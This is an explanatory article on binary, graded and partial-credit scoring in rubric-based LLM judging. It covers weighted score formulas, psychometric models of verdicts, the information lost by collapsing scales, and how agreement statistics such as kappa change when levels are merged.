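# Binary and graded partial credit in rubric-based grading of model outputs

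## How a rubric judge turns an answer into a score

Rubric-based grading measures the quality of a piece of work by checking it against a written list of requirements, called a *rubric*. Teachers grade essays and lab reports this way, and AI developers now use the method to grade the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each requirement is a *criterion*, and each criterion usually has a *weight*, a number that represents how much it matters. Human graders are slow and expensive, so a second language model, the *LLM judge*, often does the grading. The judge returns a *verdict* for each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts and weights into one score.

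The verdict on each criterion can be a plain yes or no, or it can allow *partial credit* for an answer that does some of what the criterion requires. The same answer can get quite different scores under the two methods, even when everyone agrees about what it contains.

### Grading without an answer key

Many questions have one right answer and don't need a rubric. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which material has a certain band gap and a certain density of crystal defects. The answer is gallium nitride, so comparing two strings of text is enough to grade a response. The paper's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) covers research reports by AI agents that search the web. In one sample prompt, a user who wants to move into a career with good prospects asks what to consider. Two excellent reports on this might have hardly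 a sentence in common, but they would share certain properties that an expert can write down in advance.

OpenAI's science benchmark, *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), includes both short-answer questions and problems graded with a rubric. In the Olympiad half, every answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. The Research half has problems that should take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours, and a 10-point rubric gives points for intermediate steps as well as for the conclusion. *FrontierScience* acknowledges that requiring easily checked answers limits which questions can be asked, and that rubrics are a newer and less precise instrument.

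The scores are used both to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earns higher rewards. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the automatic check with a rubric score. In its formalism, the automatic check is the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion of weight 1.

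### What the judge receives and returns

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a typical benchmark with yes-or-no criteria. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the reply. Each criterion has a sentence or two of text, a nonzero point value from −10 to +10, and a label for the quality it concerns, such as accuracy or completeness.

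*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of the benchmark to Japanese healthcare, reprints the judge's instructions. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false field. If a criterion has several parts, the judge must return false when any part is missing. However, items that follow "such as", "for example" or "including" are illustrations, and a reply need not contain them all.

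The criterion "names two side effects of the drug and says when to call a doctor" is a *compound criterion*, meaning that it has two or more parts and all of them must be present. If a reply names nausea and dizziness but doesn't say when to call a doctor, the verdict under HealthBench's instructions is false, the same as for a reply that never mentions the drug. The judge in *RuACT* (2026), which supplies rewards during training, follows nearly the same rule and marks the whole criterion "not present" if one part is missing. A judge with a middle option could return "partially met" for the reply that names only the side effects.

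HealthBench's judge grades one criterion per call and can see the points attached to it, while the judge in *RuACT* gets the whole numbered list at once, without the weights. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also make a separate call for each criterion. They worry that a judge grading several qualities together will fail to separate them, for example by giving an answer credit for accuracy because it is fluent.

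### Binary, ordinal and continuous verdicts

A *binary scale* has exactly two verdicts, met (1) and not met (0).

An *ordinal scale* puts levels in order without specifying the distances between them. "Poor, fair, good" is ordinal because the gap between poor and fair may not equal the gap between fair and good. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished ordinal scales from interval scales, on which equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. A binary scale is technically the shortest ordinal scale. The next shortest is the *ternary scale*, with three levels, which Sharma and colleagues score as 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied and 0 for not satisfied.

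Giving 0.5 for partial fulfilment is a convention, and other graders use different values. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands such as planning a trip or choosing a product. A judge scores each component of the result from 1 to 5, with written descriptions for levels 1, 3 and 5, where level 3 stands for partial fulfilment. An average of 4.25 counts as 85%, so scores are divided by five. A partially fulfilled component is therefore worth 0.6, and a component at level 1, meaning it is missing or substantially unsatisfactory, still earns 0.2.

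On a *continuous scale*, the verdict can be any value in a range, usually 0 to 1. *MathVis* (2026), a benchmark for drawing mathematical figures, uses a continuous "satisfaction degree", with the binary verdict as the special case in which only the two end points occur. For the side-effects reply, a continuous judge might return 0.5 because one of two parts is there, 0.67 because it counts the two side effects and the advice about the doctor as three items, or 0.3 because the missing advice is what keeps the patient safe. All three scores are defensible, and the wording of the criterion doesn't determine which one is right. Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately exclude continuous verdicts from their framework and instead use a short list of options, each with a fixed number.

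AI researchers use "rubric" both for graded scales and for lists of yes-or-no items. *Using rubrics online*, a University of Missouri System guide for teachers, defines a rubric as a description of gradations of quality for each criterion, from excellent to poor, and calls a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. By that definition, HealthBench would be a weighted checklist.

### The weighted score

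Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$ and $v_j$ for its verdict, a number from 0 to 1. The usual score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

that is, weight times verdict, added up over all criteria, then divided by the sum of the positive weights. The denominator is the most that any answer could earn. Dividing by it puts a rubric of six criteria and a rubric of forty on the same footing, with 1 as full marks on both. HealthBench applies the formula to binary verdicts and Sharma and colleagues apply it to ternary ones. It is not the only possible rule; Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, also tried showing the judge the entire rubric and asking for one overall rating.

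Negative weights belong to criteria that describe faults. If the fault is present, the criterion is "met" and its points are subtracted from the total. A good reply should therefore be marked false on the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". The HealthBench instructions include several lines directing the judge to report whether the fault is present, not whether the reply is good. Negative weights are left out of the denominator, so avoiding a fault prevents a loss of points but earns none.

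Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print a case that shows how much a negative criterion can do. A clinician reports that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The rubric has four criteria:

- calls for emergency help within the first sentence or two (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
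- gives specific doses for the clotting factor (+8)

The reply mentions fluids but gives no doses and no advice to call anyone. It gains 7 points and loses 10, so it scores −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If it had advised calling for help at the start, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. If it had given that advice only at the end, neither of the first two criteria would apply and the score would be 7 out of 25, or 0.28. Two yes-or-no criteria with opposite signs therefore create three levels (early, late, never), although no single verdict has a middle level.

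Descriptions differ on what happens to a score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each reply's negative score to zero. Hisada and colleagues average over all conversations before clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) likewise allows a single conversation to score below zero. If one reply scores −0.12 and another 0.50, the first method gives an average of 0.25 and the second gives 0.19.

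Another option is to use no negative weights. Gunjal and colleagues reword each pitfall as a positive criterion ("The response avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight. However, an empty response also earns these points, because it contains no misinformation. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark built on professional spreadsheets, also has prohibitions that an empty response meets, so each of its rubrics includes at least one criterion that requires content.

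### A rubric worked through

Suppose a patient asks about a newly prescribed drug, and the rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. The reply gives the right dose, names two side effects without saying when to call a doctor, and never asks about other medicines. On a ternary scale, the judge marks the three criteria full, partial and none, in that order.

To compare a three-level scale with a binary scale, one can reduce the three levels to two. *Strict collapsing* counts "partially met" as not met, and *lenient collapsing* counts it as met.

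| Criterion | Weight | Ternary verdict | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names two side effects and says when to call a doctor | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks about other medicines | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.65** | **0.50** | **0.80** |

The ternary score is (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 10, exactly halfway between the strict and lenient scores. This holds for any rubric whose scores aren't clipped, because 0.5 is the midpoint of 0 and 1 and the formula is linear. We can therefore calculate the lenient score from the other two. Sharma and colleagues report 0.677 for Google's Gemini research agent on the ternary scale and 0.615 after strict collapsing, so its lenient score must be about 0.74. For Perplexity's agent they report 0.566 and 0.487, which puts its lenient score at about 0.65. The agents rank in the same order under all three methods,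 but the share of the rubric requirements that Gemini's agent meets ranges from about three fifths to three quarters, depending on how much credit "partially" earns.

Strict collapsing also makes grading stricter only for positive criteria. When a criterion describes a fault, an answer that partly commits it receives half the penalty on the ternary scale but none after the collapse, so its score rises.

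### Three places where partial credit can arise

The side-effects row of the table shows partial credit within one criterion. A grader has it only if the scale has something between none and full. Sometimes the levels come with their own descriptions. In a sample chemistry rubric from Wang and colleagues, an answer earns 1.0 point for explaining that the traditional synthesis of a dye-like molecule gives little control over particular positions in its ring, 0.5 for mentioning limitations without that focus, and 0 for missing them. (The same paper describes its rubric items in general as pass/fail conditions, so the two formats evidently live together in one benchmark.)

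An answer can also get partial credit when the judge's verdicts are added up, even if each criterion is all-or-nothing. A reply that meets half of a HealthBench rubric by weight, and commits none of the listed faults, scores 0.5 although every verdict was 0 or 1. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 133 tasks for agents that operate a phone, has an average of 8.4 criteria per task. In one of its test settings, the average share of criteria met ranged from 29% for the weakest model to 81% for the strongest, and the leading agents met most of the criteria even on tasks they failed. A rubric author can also split a criterion into narrower ones so that partial credit comes from the sum. If the side-effects criterion is split into "names two side effects" and "says when to call a doctor", a reply that meets only the first gets a 1 and a 0, where it would previously have gotten a single 0.5 or 0.

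The last place is a pass mark on the total, which turns the score back into a yes or no. The higher the mark, the less an answer can leave out and still pass. Wang and colleagues set it at 7 points out of 10, so an answer can miss up to three points and pass. With that mark, the drug reply above would fail with a score of 0.65 or 0.50 but pass with 0.80. *GDP.xlsx* uses the strictest pass mark, ranking models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion, so partial credit does not affect the ranking.

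Pass rates can depend heavily on the pass mark. Huang and colleagues pass a task if it scores at least 85% of the maximum and no component scores below 3. When they recomputed the results for 19 combinations of model and agent software, 53.86% of runs passed at a mark of 75%, 31.72% at 85%, and 7.38% at 95%. The ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 to the official ranking for every mark they tried between 75% and 90%. Dropping the minimum component score let through only five more runs. A system can still rank differently by pass rate than by average score. An agent called Qwen Code, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, came seventeenth of the 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate.

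## What is lost when a range of quality is cut into two, three or five levels

Most verdicts depend on a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as how well a reply warns the patient in the example about side effects. One reply mentions feeling "a bit off", another names nausea and dizziness, and a third adds the signs that should prompt a call to the doctor. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, treat a verdict as a comparison of this hidden quantity with one or more *thresholds*. A yes-or-no verdict has one threshold, a three-level verdict has two, and a five-level verdict has four.

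*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a question on a mathematics test, which is marked right or wrong even though the knowledge behind the answer comes in degrees. Cutting a range into levels loses information only when the thing being graded varies by degree. A criterion such as "States the correct dose" is close to a plain fact about a reply, so a yes-or-no verdict on it loses little or nothing.

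### Three models of a verdict

Near a threshold, the verdict could go either way. *Item response theory*, the branch of psychometrics that deals with single test questions, therefore describes the probability of each verdict. For a binary verdict, the usual formula is the two-parameter model:

$$P(Y=1\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $Y$ is the verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met) and $\theta$ is the hidden quality of the reply, in standard deviations above or below the average reply. The threshold $b$ is the quality at which both verdicts are equally likely. The *discrimination* $a$ determines how steeply the probability rises around $b$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Each criterion has its own $a$ and $b$, but all the criteria in a rubric normally share the reply's $\theta$. That sharing lets a statistician estimate the whole set from a table of verdicts.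 (Developers can also use such models to turn verdicts into training rewards.)

Suppose the side-effects criterion has $a=2$ and $b=0.8$. If the reply that names two side effects but doesn't say when to call a doctor is of average quality ($\theta=0$), its probability of being graded "met" is $1/(1+e^{1.6})$, or 0.17. A much better reply, at $\theta=2$, has a probability of 0.92.

Samejima's *graded response model* extends this to several ordered levels by using the same curve once per threshold. Number the levels 0 for none, 1 for partial and 2 for full. Then

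$$P(Y\ge k\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

is the probability of reaching level $k$ or higher, and $b_k$ is the threshold for doing so. The probability of landing exactly on "partial" is the probability of at least partial minus the probability of full. If we keep $b_2=0.8$ for full credit and put $b_1=-0.8$ for partial credit, the example reply has a probability of 0.83 of getting at least partial credit and 0.17 of getting full credit. That leaves 0.66 for "partial" itself and 0.17 for "none".

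Strict collapsing keeps only $b_2$, which gives the binary model above. Lenient collapsing keeps only $b_1$. The reply's chance of passing is therefore about one in six under strict collapsing and five in six under lenient collapsing, even though the judge reads it the same way.

Masters's *partial credit model* compares each level with its neighbour:

$$P(Y=k\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\theta-\delta_j)\right)}{\sum_{m=0}^{2}\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\theta-\delta_j)\right)}$$

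The symbol $\delta_j$ is the quality at which levels $j-1$ and $j$ are equally likely. The index $m$ runs over all three levels so that the probabilities add up to 1. For level 0, the inner sum is empty and equals zero. The model has no $a$ because it gives every step of every criterion the same slope. With $\delta_1=-0.8$ and $\delta_2=0.8$, the three numerators for the example reply are 1, 2.23 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.24, 0.53 and 0.24. These differ from Samejima's partly because the slope is 1 instead of 2, and partly because $\delta_1$ separates "none" only from "partial", whereas $b_1$ separates "none" from everything above it.

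### How much each scale loses

Suppose a judge reads quality without error, quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the judge says "met" for every reply above the average. Any information about quality that is missing from the verdicts was then lost through the cut alone.

Let $X$ be the quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $D$ be the verdict, 1 above the mean and 0 below. The covariance of the two is

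$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,D)=\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399$$

The correlation between $X$ and $D$ is their covariance, 0.399, divided by both standard deviations. $X$ has a standard deviation of 1, and $D$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, has one of 0.5, so the correlation is 0.399/0.5, or 0.798. Its square, 0.637, is the share of the variance in quality that the verdicts capture.

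With a normal distribution, a binary scale preserves the most information when the threshold splits the cases evenly. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives the correlation between the original and binary scores for any threshold as $h/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $h$ is the height of the bell curve at the threshold and $p$ is the share of cases on one side of it. With the threshold one standard deviation from the mean, the correlation is 0.66 and the binary score captures 44% of the variance. At one and a half standard deviations, it captures only 27%. A rubric criterion that 84% of replies meet (or fail) is therefore much less informative about the underlying quality than one that splits them evenly.

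The same calculation works for more levels. The table assumes equal-sized groups and equal steps between scores. The last column is for a judge whose reading is half noise.

| Levels | Correlation with quality | Variance captured | Answers needed, relative to a continuous score | Correlation when half the variance of the judge's reading is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 64% | 1.57 | 0.56 |
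| 3 | 0.89 | 79% | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 89% | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Continuous | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

(The five-level correlation rises to 0.95 if each level is scored at the average quality of its own group.)

Cutting a range of quality into levels loses the variation among answers that share a level. That variation depends on the square of the level's width, so the loss shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. If every quality from worst to best is equally common, $K$ equal levels lose exactly $1/K^2$ of the variance, which is 25% for two levels, 11% for three and 4% for five. *Scale Coarseness*, a chapter of an online statistics guide, lists the corresponding correlations between level and quality as 0.866, 0.943 and 0.980. On a bell curve the loss falls more slowly because the top and bottom groups have long tails, so they combine answers that are far apart. If the bell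 curve is cut into groups of equal size, the third level recovers 16 percentage points of variance, and the fourth and fifth together recover about 10.

Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, consider how to explain a trend to the public. They compare the top group with the bottom group and set the middle aside, which is equivalent to scoring three levels at equal steps. Their best three-way cut of a normal distribution puts 27% of the cases at each end. It has 81% of the efficiency of the full data, against 63% for two halves, so the third level recovers about half of the efficiency lost by splitting in two. Both methods do worse with long-tailed distributions. For one that they tried, three levels kept 74% of the efficiency and two levels kept 49%.

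*Scale Coarseness* distinguishes *dichotomising*, which means cutting scores in two after someone has recorded them, as in strict collapsing, from giving a judge only two options from the start, so that the finer scores never exist. The distinction matters when applying these results to rubrics because the loss has the same form in both cases only if the judge reads the answer the same way whatever the options are. The formulas can't show whether the judge does.

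### Do graded scales need larger samples?

Finer scales need less data, even though they have more levels to fill, when the aim is the usual one of finding out whether quality is related to something else or differs between two models. Precision depends on the captured variance, and yes-or-no verdicts split at the median capture 63.7% of it. A benchmark with such verdicts therefore needs about 57% more answers (1/0.637 ≈ 1.57) than one with continuous scores to reach the same precision.

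Cohen calculates how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation. For a correlation of 0.30, it needs 84 cases with the original scores and 133 if the scores are split at the mean. For a correlation of 0.20, the number rises from 193 to 304. Splitting the scores one standard deviation from the mean more than doubles the number needed with the original scores.

The result for comparing two models is almost identical. Suppose one model's replies are better than the other's by 0.2 standard deviations on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs 393 replies per model with a continuous score, 494 with three levels and 615 with two. These figures assume an accurate judge and thresholds in the middle of the range.

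The worry has some basis, because a five-level scale can take more data to check and calibrate than a two-level one, even though it takes less data to use. A hundred answers split evenly give 50 per level on a two-level scale but only 20 on a five-level scale, so an estimate of how often the judge errs at a particular level will be rougher on the longer scale. A graded response model also has four thresholds to estimate per criterion with five levels, compared with one for two levels.

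Small trials can easily favor the wrong scale. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each of several combinations of sample size and true correlation, and counted how often a median split raised the observed correlation. With 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, it did so by chance in 2,430 samples. With 300 cases, the count fell to 434. So if yes-or-no verdicts track expert ratings better than graded ones in a pilot on 50 answers, that is weak evidence for the yes-or-no scale.

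The loss is greater when both sides of the comparison have two levels, for instance when a developer checks binary verdicts against experts' binary labels. Cohen estimated that cutting both variables at their means multiplies their correlation by 0.637. MacCallum and colleagues gave the correct formula, under which a correlation of $r$ becomes $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$. The two formulas nearly agree for weak correlations (0.40 becomes about 0.26 under both), but 0.90 becomes 0.71 instead of Cohen's 0.57. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a blog post on dichotomising, partly blames this kind of loss for the long-held belief that basketball players have no "hot hand". Researchers had predicted hits and misses from earlier hits and misses, and the effect was too faint in such data for them to detect.

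### When the judge is noisy

Real judges make random errors when they read an answer's quality. Let the *reliability* $\rho$ be the share of the variance in a judge's readings that reflects actual quality rather than error. The correlation between reading and quality is then $\sqrt{\rho}$. If the judge cuts the reading into levels, the correlation between level and quality is $\sqrt{\rho}$ times what it would be without error. At $\rho=0.5$, the gap in correlation between two and five levels shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10, as the last column of the table shows.

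The *proportional* advantage of a finer scale doesn't shrink when the judge is noisy, however. Cohen states that the loss from cutting is separate from the loss from measurement error, and the correlation drops by the same factor whether or not the scores are noisy. With a noisy judge, every scale needs more answers, but a two-level scale still needs 1.57 times as many as a continuous one. Noise is therefore a weaker argument against a finer scale than it sounds, at least when the judge grades each answer once.

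Averaging over several judges recovers some of the information lost in binary grading. When five judges with independent errors each return a yes or no, a reply far above the threshold gets five yeses and a reply just above it may get three, so the average is a graded score. At $\rho=0.5$, the average of five binary verdicts captures 68% of the variance in quality, compared with 83% for the average of five continuous scores. The binary average captures 82% as much variance as the continuous one, up from 64% with a single judge. This gain depends on the judges making errors, because five error-free judges would all return the same verdict.

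The advantage can also shrink if the extra levels add measurement error, which Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) warn is likely when raters are offered more options than they can tell apart. Based on the table, moving from two levels to three stops being worthwhile if it lowers the reliability of the judge's reading by roughly a fifth, say from 0.80 to 0.64. For a move from two levels to five, reliability would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.57.

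Language-model judges make many small errors on graded criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with four ordinal criteria. Depending on the criterion, the judge chose the same level as the reference label in 38% to 58% of cases and was within one level in 85% to 93%. An error of one level changes the score less on a long scale than on a short one, where it can be the difference between no credit and full credit.

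### Whether "partially met" is worth exactly half

Scoring "partially met" as 0.5 assumes that the step from none to partial is as large as the step from partial to full. Suppose one model's replies all partially meet a criterion, while half of another's fully meet it and half don't meet it at all. Both models average 0.5, but the first is better if partial fulfilment is worth 0.6, and the second is better if it is worth 0.3. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't settle which is better, because that depends on how much partial fulfilment is worth.

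One can try to derive the value of "partial" from the distribution of quality, by assigning each level the average quality of its answers. If quality is normally distributed and the three levels are equally common, the averages are −1.09, 0 and 1.09 standard deviations, so "partial" should be worth 0.5. If 60% of answers are marked none, 20% partial and 20% full, it should be worth 0.58. If 10% are none, 20% partial and 70% full, it should be worth 0.40. "Partial" can therefore represent a different fraction of the distance from none to full on an easy criterion than on a hard one.

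Equal steps fit less well on longer scales. With five equal groups, the averages are −1.40, −0.53, 0, 0.53 and 1.40, so the outer steps are more than one and a half times as large as the inner ones. *Correlation Coefficients*, a note from the Rasch measurement community (which works with models like Masters's), also finds that whole-number steps are exact for two and three categories but place the extreme categories of longer scales too close to the middle.

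In practice, equal steps rank individual answers almost as well as group averages do. For the five equal groups, the correlation is 0.942 with equal steps and 0.947 with group averages. If Masters's model holds, the levels can be scored 0, 1 and 2 even when the steps are uneven, because the sum of a reply's level numbers contains all the information its verdicts give about $\theta$, wherever the $\delta$ values lie. Half credit is then the right way to *order* replies that face the same criteria. But a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in quality as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, although people assume it does when they compare average scores.

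The $\delta$ values also show whether the middle level works. Reversing the two values in the example gives $\delta_1=0.8$ and $\delta_2=-0.8$, and the average reply then has a probability of 0.41 of "none", 0.18 of "partial" and 0.41 of "full". Psychometricians call these thresholds *disordered*: "partial" is not the most likely verdict at any level of quality. Thresholds can't be reversed in Samejima's model, because the probability of at least partial credit is never below that of full credit. The same data would instead give two thresholds that are almost equal.

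Disorder often means that raters use the middle level for something other than a middle amount. They may pick it when they are unsure, or when the criterion doesn't seem to apply. University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), a press release about a study of questionnaire scales by the psychologist Simms and colleagues, reports that some respondents using a five-point scale don't treat the "three" as lying between "two" and "four", which is one reason Simms prefers six options.

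Disordered thresholds can also appear when judges grade carefully. If almost every reply that names the side effects also says when to call a doctor, few replies will be half complete, so careful judges will rarely choose "partial". Anyone who finds this pattern should therefore read some of the answers marked "partial" before dropping the level.

### Studies of scale length

The calculations above assume ideal distributions. Psychologists have also studied for about a century how many response options people can use, and Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, report one of the more thorough experiments. In it, 149 people, mostly students, rated a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service eleven times, once on each scale with 2 to 11 options and once on a scale from 0 to 100. Within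 about three weeks, 129 of them completed the whole questionnaire again.

| Options | Correlation between first and second rating | Correlation with overall rating of the place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Repeatability was significantly better with six to ten options than with two or three, but the 101-point scale was significantly less repeatable than the eight- and nine-point scales. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that longer scales improve repeatability than that they improve accuracy. The overall rating also came from the same people on the same questionnaire, so it is hardly an independent standard.

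The three-point scale did no better than the two-point scale on either measure, although in theory the third level should help most. It was also the worst of all the scales at separating people who liked the place from people who didn't, though only its differences from the 9- and 101-point scales were significant. Preston and Colman don't explain this. The two-point scale probably did so well because they added up five ratings per person, and five yes-or-no answers give a graded total from 0 to 5. That would also explain why using two options lost much less here than the 0.80 figure for a single median split would suggest.

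Earlier experiments produced conflicting results, as Preston and Colman's review shows. Matell and Jacoby (1971) tried scales with 2 to 19 options and concluded that the number of options made no difference to reliability or validity. Bendig (1954) found that agreement between raters was roughly constant for scales of three to nine options and dropped at eleven. These studies differed so much in people, objects and methods that they don't establish a single best number of options.

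Simulations allow more control because the researcher knows the true values. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, Lozano and colleagues simulated samples of 50 to 500 respondents answering 30 questions, with two to nine options per question. Reliability and validity both improved with more options, most clearly up to four, and hardly at all from seven onwards. They recommend four to seven options. Their result agrees well with the diminishing returns in the table of variance captured, partly because simulated respondents don't get tired or choose the middle option to avoid deciding.

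Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, compared the scores that different scales produced, but did not test reliability. A market research firm telephoned members of the public and asked eight questions, which 300 people answered on a five-point scale, 250 on a seven-point scale and 185 on a ten-point scale. After Dawes rescaled the answers to a range of ten, the five- and seven-point averages matched, but the ten-point average was 0.3 lower. The spread and shape of the answers barely differed. A shift of 0.3 out of 10 is small for a customer survey, but it could easily exceed the gap between two neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so scores from different scales aren't interchangeable even after rescaling. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite this human research as a reason to test whether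 language-model judges are also sensitive to the scale.

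## Why agreement figures for two-level and three-level grading cannot be compared directly

Most agreement statistics change with the number of levels on the scale, even when the judge's and the human experts' underlying assessments of each answer stay the same. Some statistics favor short scales and others favor long ones. This makes them a poor guide for choosing a scale, though developers often pick the one on which the judge agrees best with the experts.

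### Four agreement statistics

Suppose a human expert and an LLM judge each grade the same 100 answers on one three-level criterion. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge: met | Judge: partial | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: met** | 40 | 6 | 2 | 48 |
| **Human: partial** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| **Human: not met** | 2 | 6 | 20 | 28 |
| **Total** | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

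*Raw agreement* is the share of answers to which both graders give the same verdict. These answers are on the diagonal, 40 + 8 + 20, so raw agreement is 68%.

Some of those matches would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge kept its total for each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. The human says "met" 48% of the time and the judge 50%, so they would both say it in 24% of cases by chance. The other two levels add 4.8% and 8.4%, which makes $p_e$ 0.372 and kappa 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

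Ordinary kappa treats confusing "met" with "not met" as no worse than confusing "met" with "partial". *Quadratic-weighted kappa* penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the levels, so a one-level miss has a penalty of 1 and a two-level miss has a penalty of 4. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. In the table those averages are 0.44 and 1.48, which gives 0.70. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports this version for the one score it grades on ordered levels, because exact matching would treat a near miss like a distant one. On a two-level scale the weights make no difference, since every disagreement is one level apart.

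*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each level. A level's F1 is twice the number of answers that both graders put there, divided by the sum of the human's and the judge's totals for that level. In the table, "met" gets 80/98, or 0.82, "partial" gets 16/44, or 0.36, and "not met" gets 40/58, or 0.69, so the average is 0.62. Every level counts equally, however rare it is, so frequent disagreement about the middle level can lower the average considerably.

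Macro F1 does not correct for chance. A judge that assigns verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the human, gets a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two, a 17-point difference due only to the number of levels.

### What happens when levels are merged

If we apply strict collapsing to both graders' verdicts, they still agree on every answer they agreed on before, and they now also agree on every answer that one called "partial" and the other "not met". Merging levels therefore can't lower raw agreement. It raises raw agreement by exactly the share of answers on which the graders had disagreed between the merged levels. In the table that is 8 + 6 = 14 answers, so raw agreement rises from 68% to 82%. Lenient collapsing also removes 14 disagreements, so it gives 82% too.

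Merging two levels can raise or lower kappa, because it also raises the agreement expected by chance. In the table, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.64 under strict collapsing and to 0.56 under lenient collapsing. It can fall on a harder criterion, such as one that each grader marks "met" for only 5 answers out of 100. The graders agree on 2 of those 5, and each calls the other's remaining 3 "partial". They also agree on 42 "partial" answers and 50 "not met" answers. Raw agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.89. Strict collapsing leaves raw agreement at 94%, since neither grader confused "partial" with "not met", but kappa falls to 0.37. Most of the original kappa came from the graders' agreement on which answers were "partial" and which were "not met", and the merged scale no longer separates the two.

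Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that this holds for practically any table with three or more categories: there is always one pair that raises kappa when combined and another that lowers it. Kappa rises if

$$\frac{p_{ij}+p_{ji}}{p_{i+}p_{+j}+p_{j+}p_{+i}}>\frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e}$$

The left side is the share of cases in which the graders confused categories $i$ and $j$, divided by the share expected by chance. The right side is the same ratio for all disagreements together. Merging two categories therefore raises kappa when graders confuse them more often, relative to chance, than they disagree overall. Warrens illustrates this with data from 1960 in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.492 with all three descriptions and 0.308, 0.524 or 0.560 with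 two of them combined, depending on which two.

Personality types have no order, so any two can be combined, but with ordered levels it only makes sense to merge neighbours, as Warrens (2015) points out in *Additive kappa can be increased by combining adjacent categories*. That paper deals with versions of kappa in which penalties add up along the scale. The simplest is linear-weighted kappa, where the penalty is the number of levels between the two verdicts. It equals a weighted average of the kappas of the shorter scales made by merging neighbours. For the invented table it is 0.61, between the 0.64 of strict collapsing and the 0.56 of lenient collapsing. Unless the two collapsed values are equal, one of them will be higher than the linear-weighted kappa of the full scale, so anyone who tries both and reports the higher one will seem to have improved agreement.

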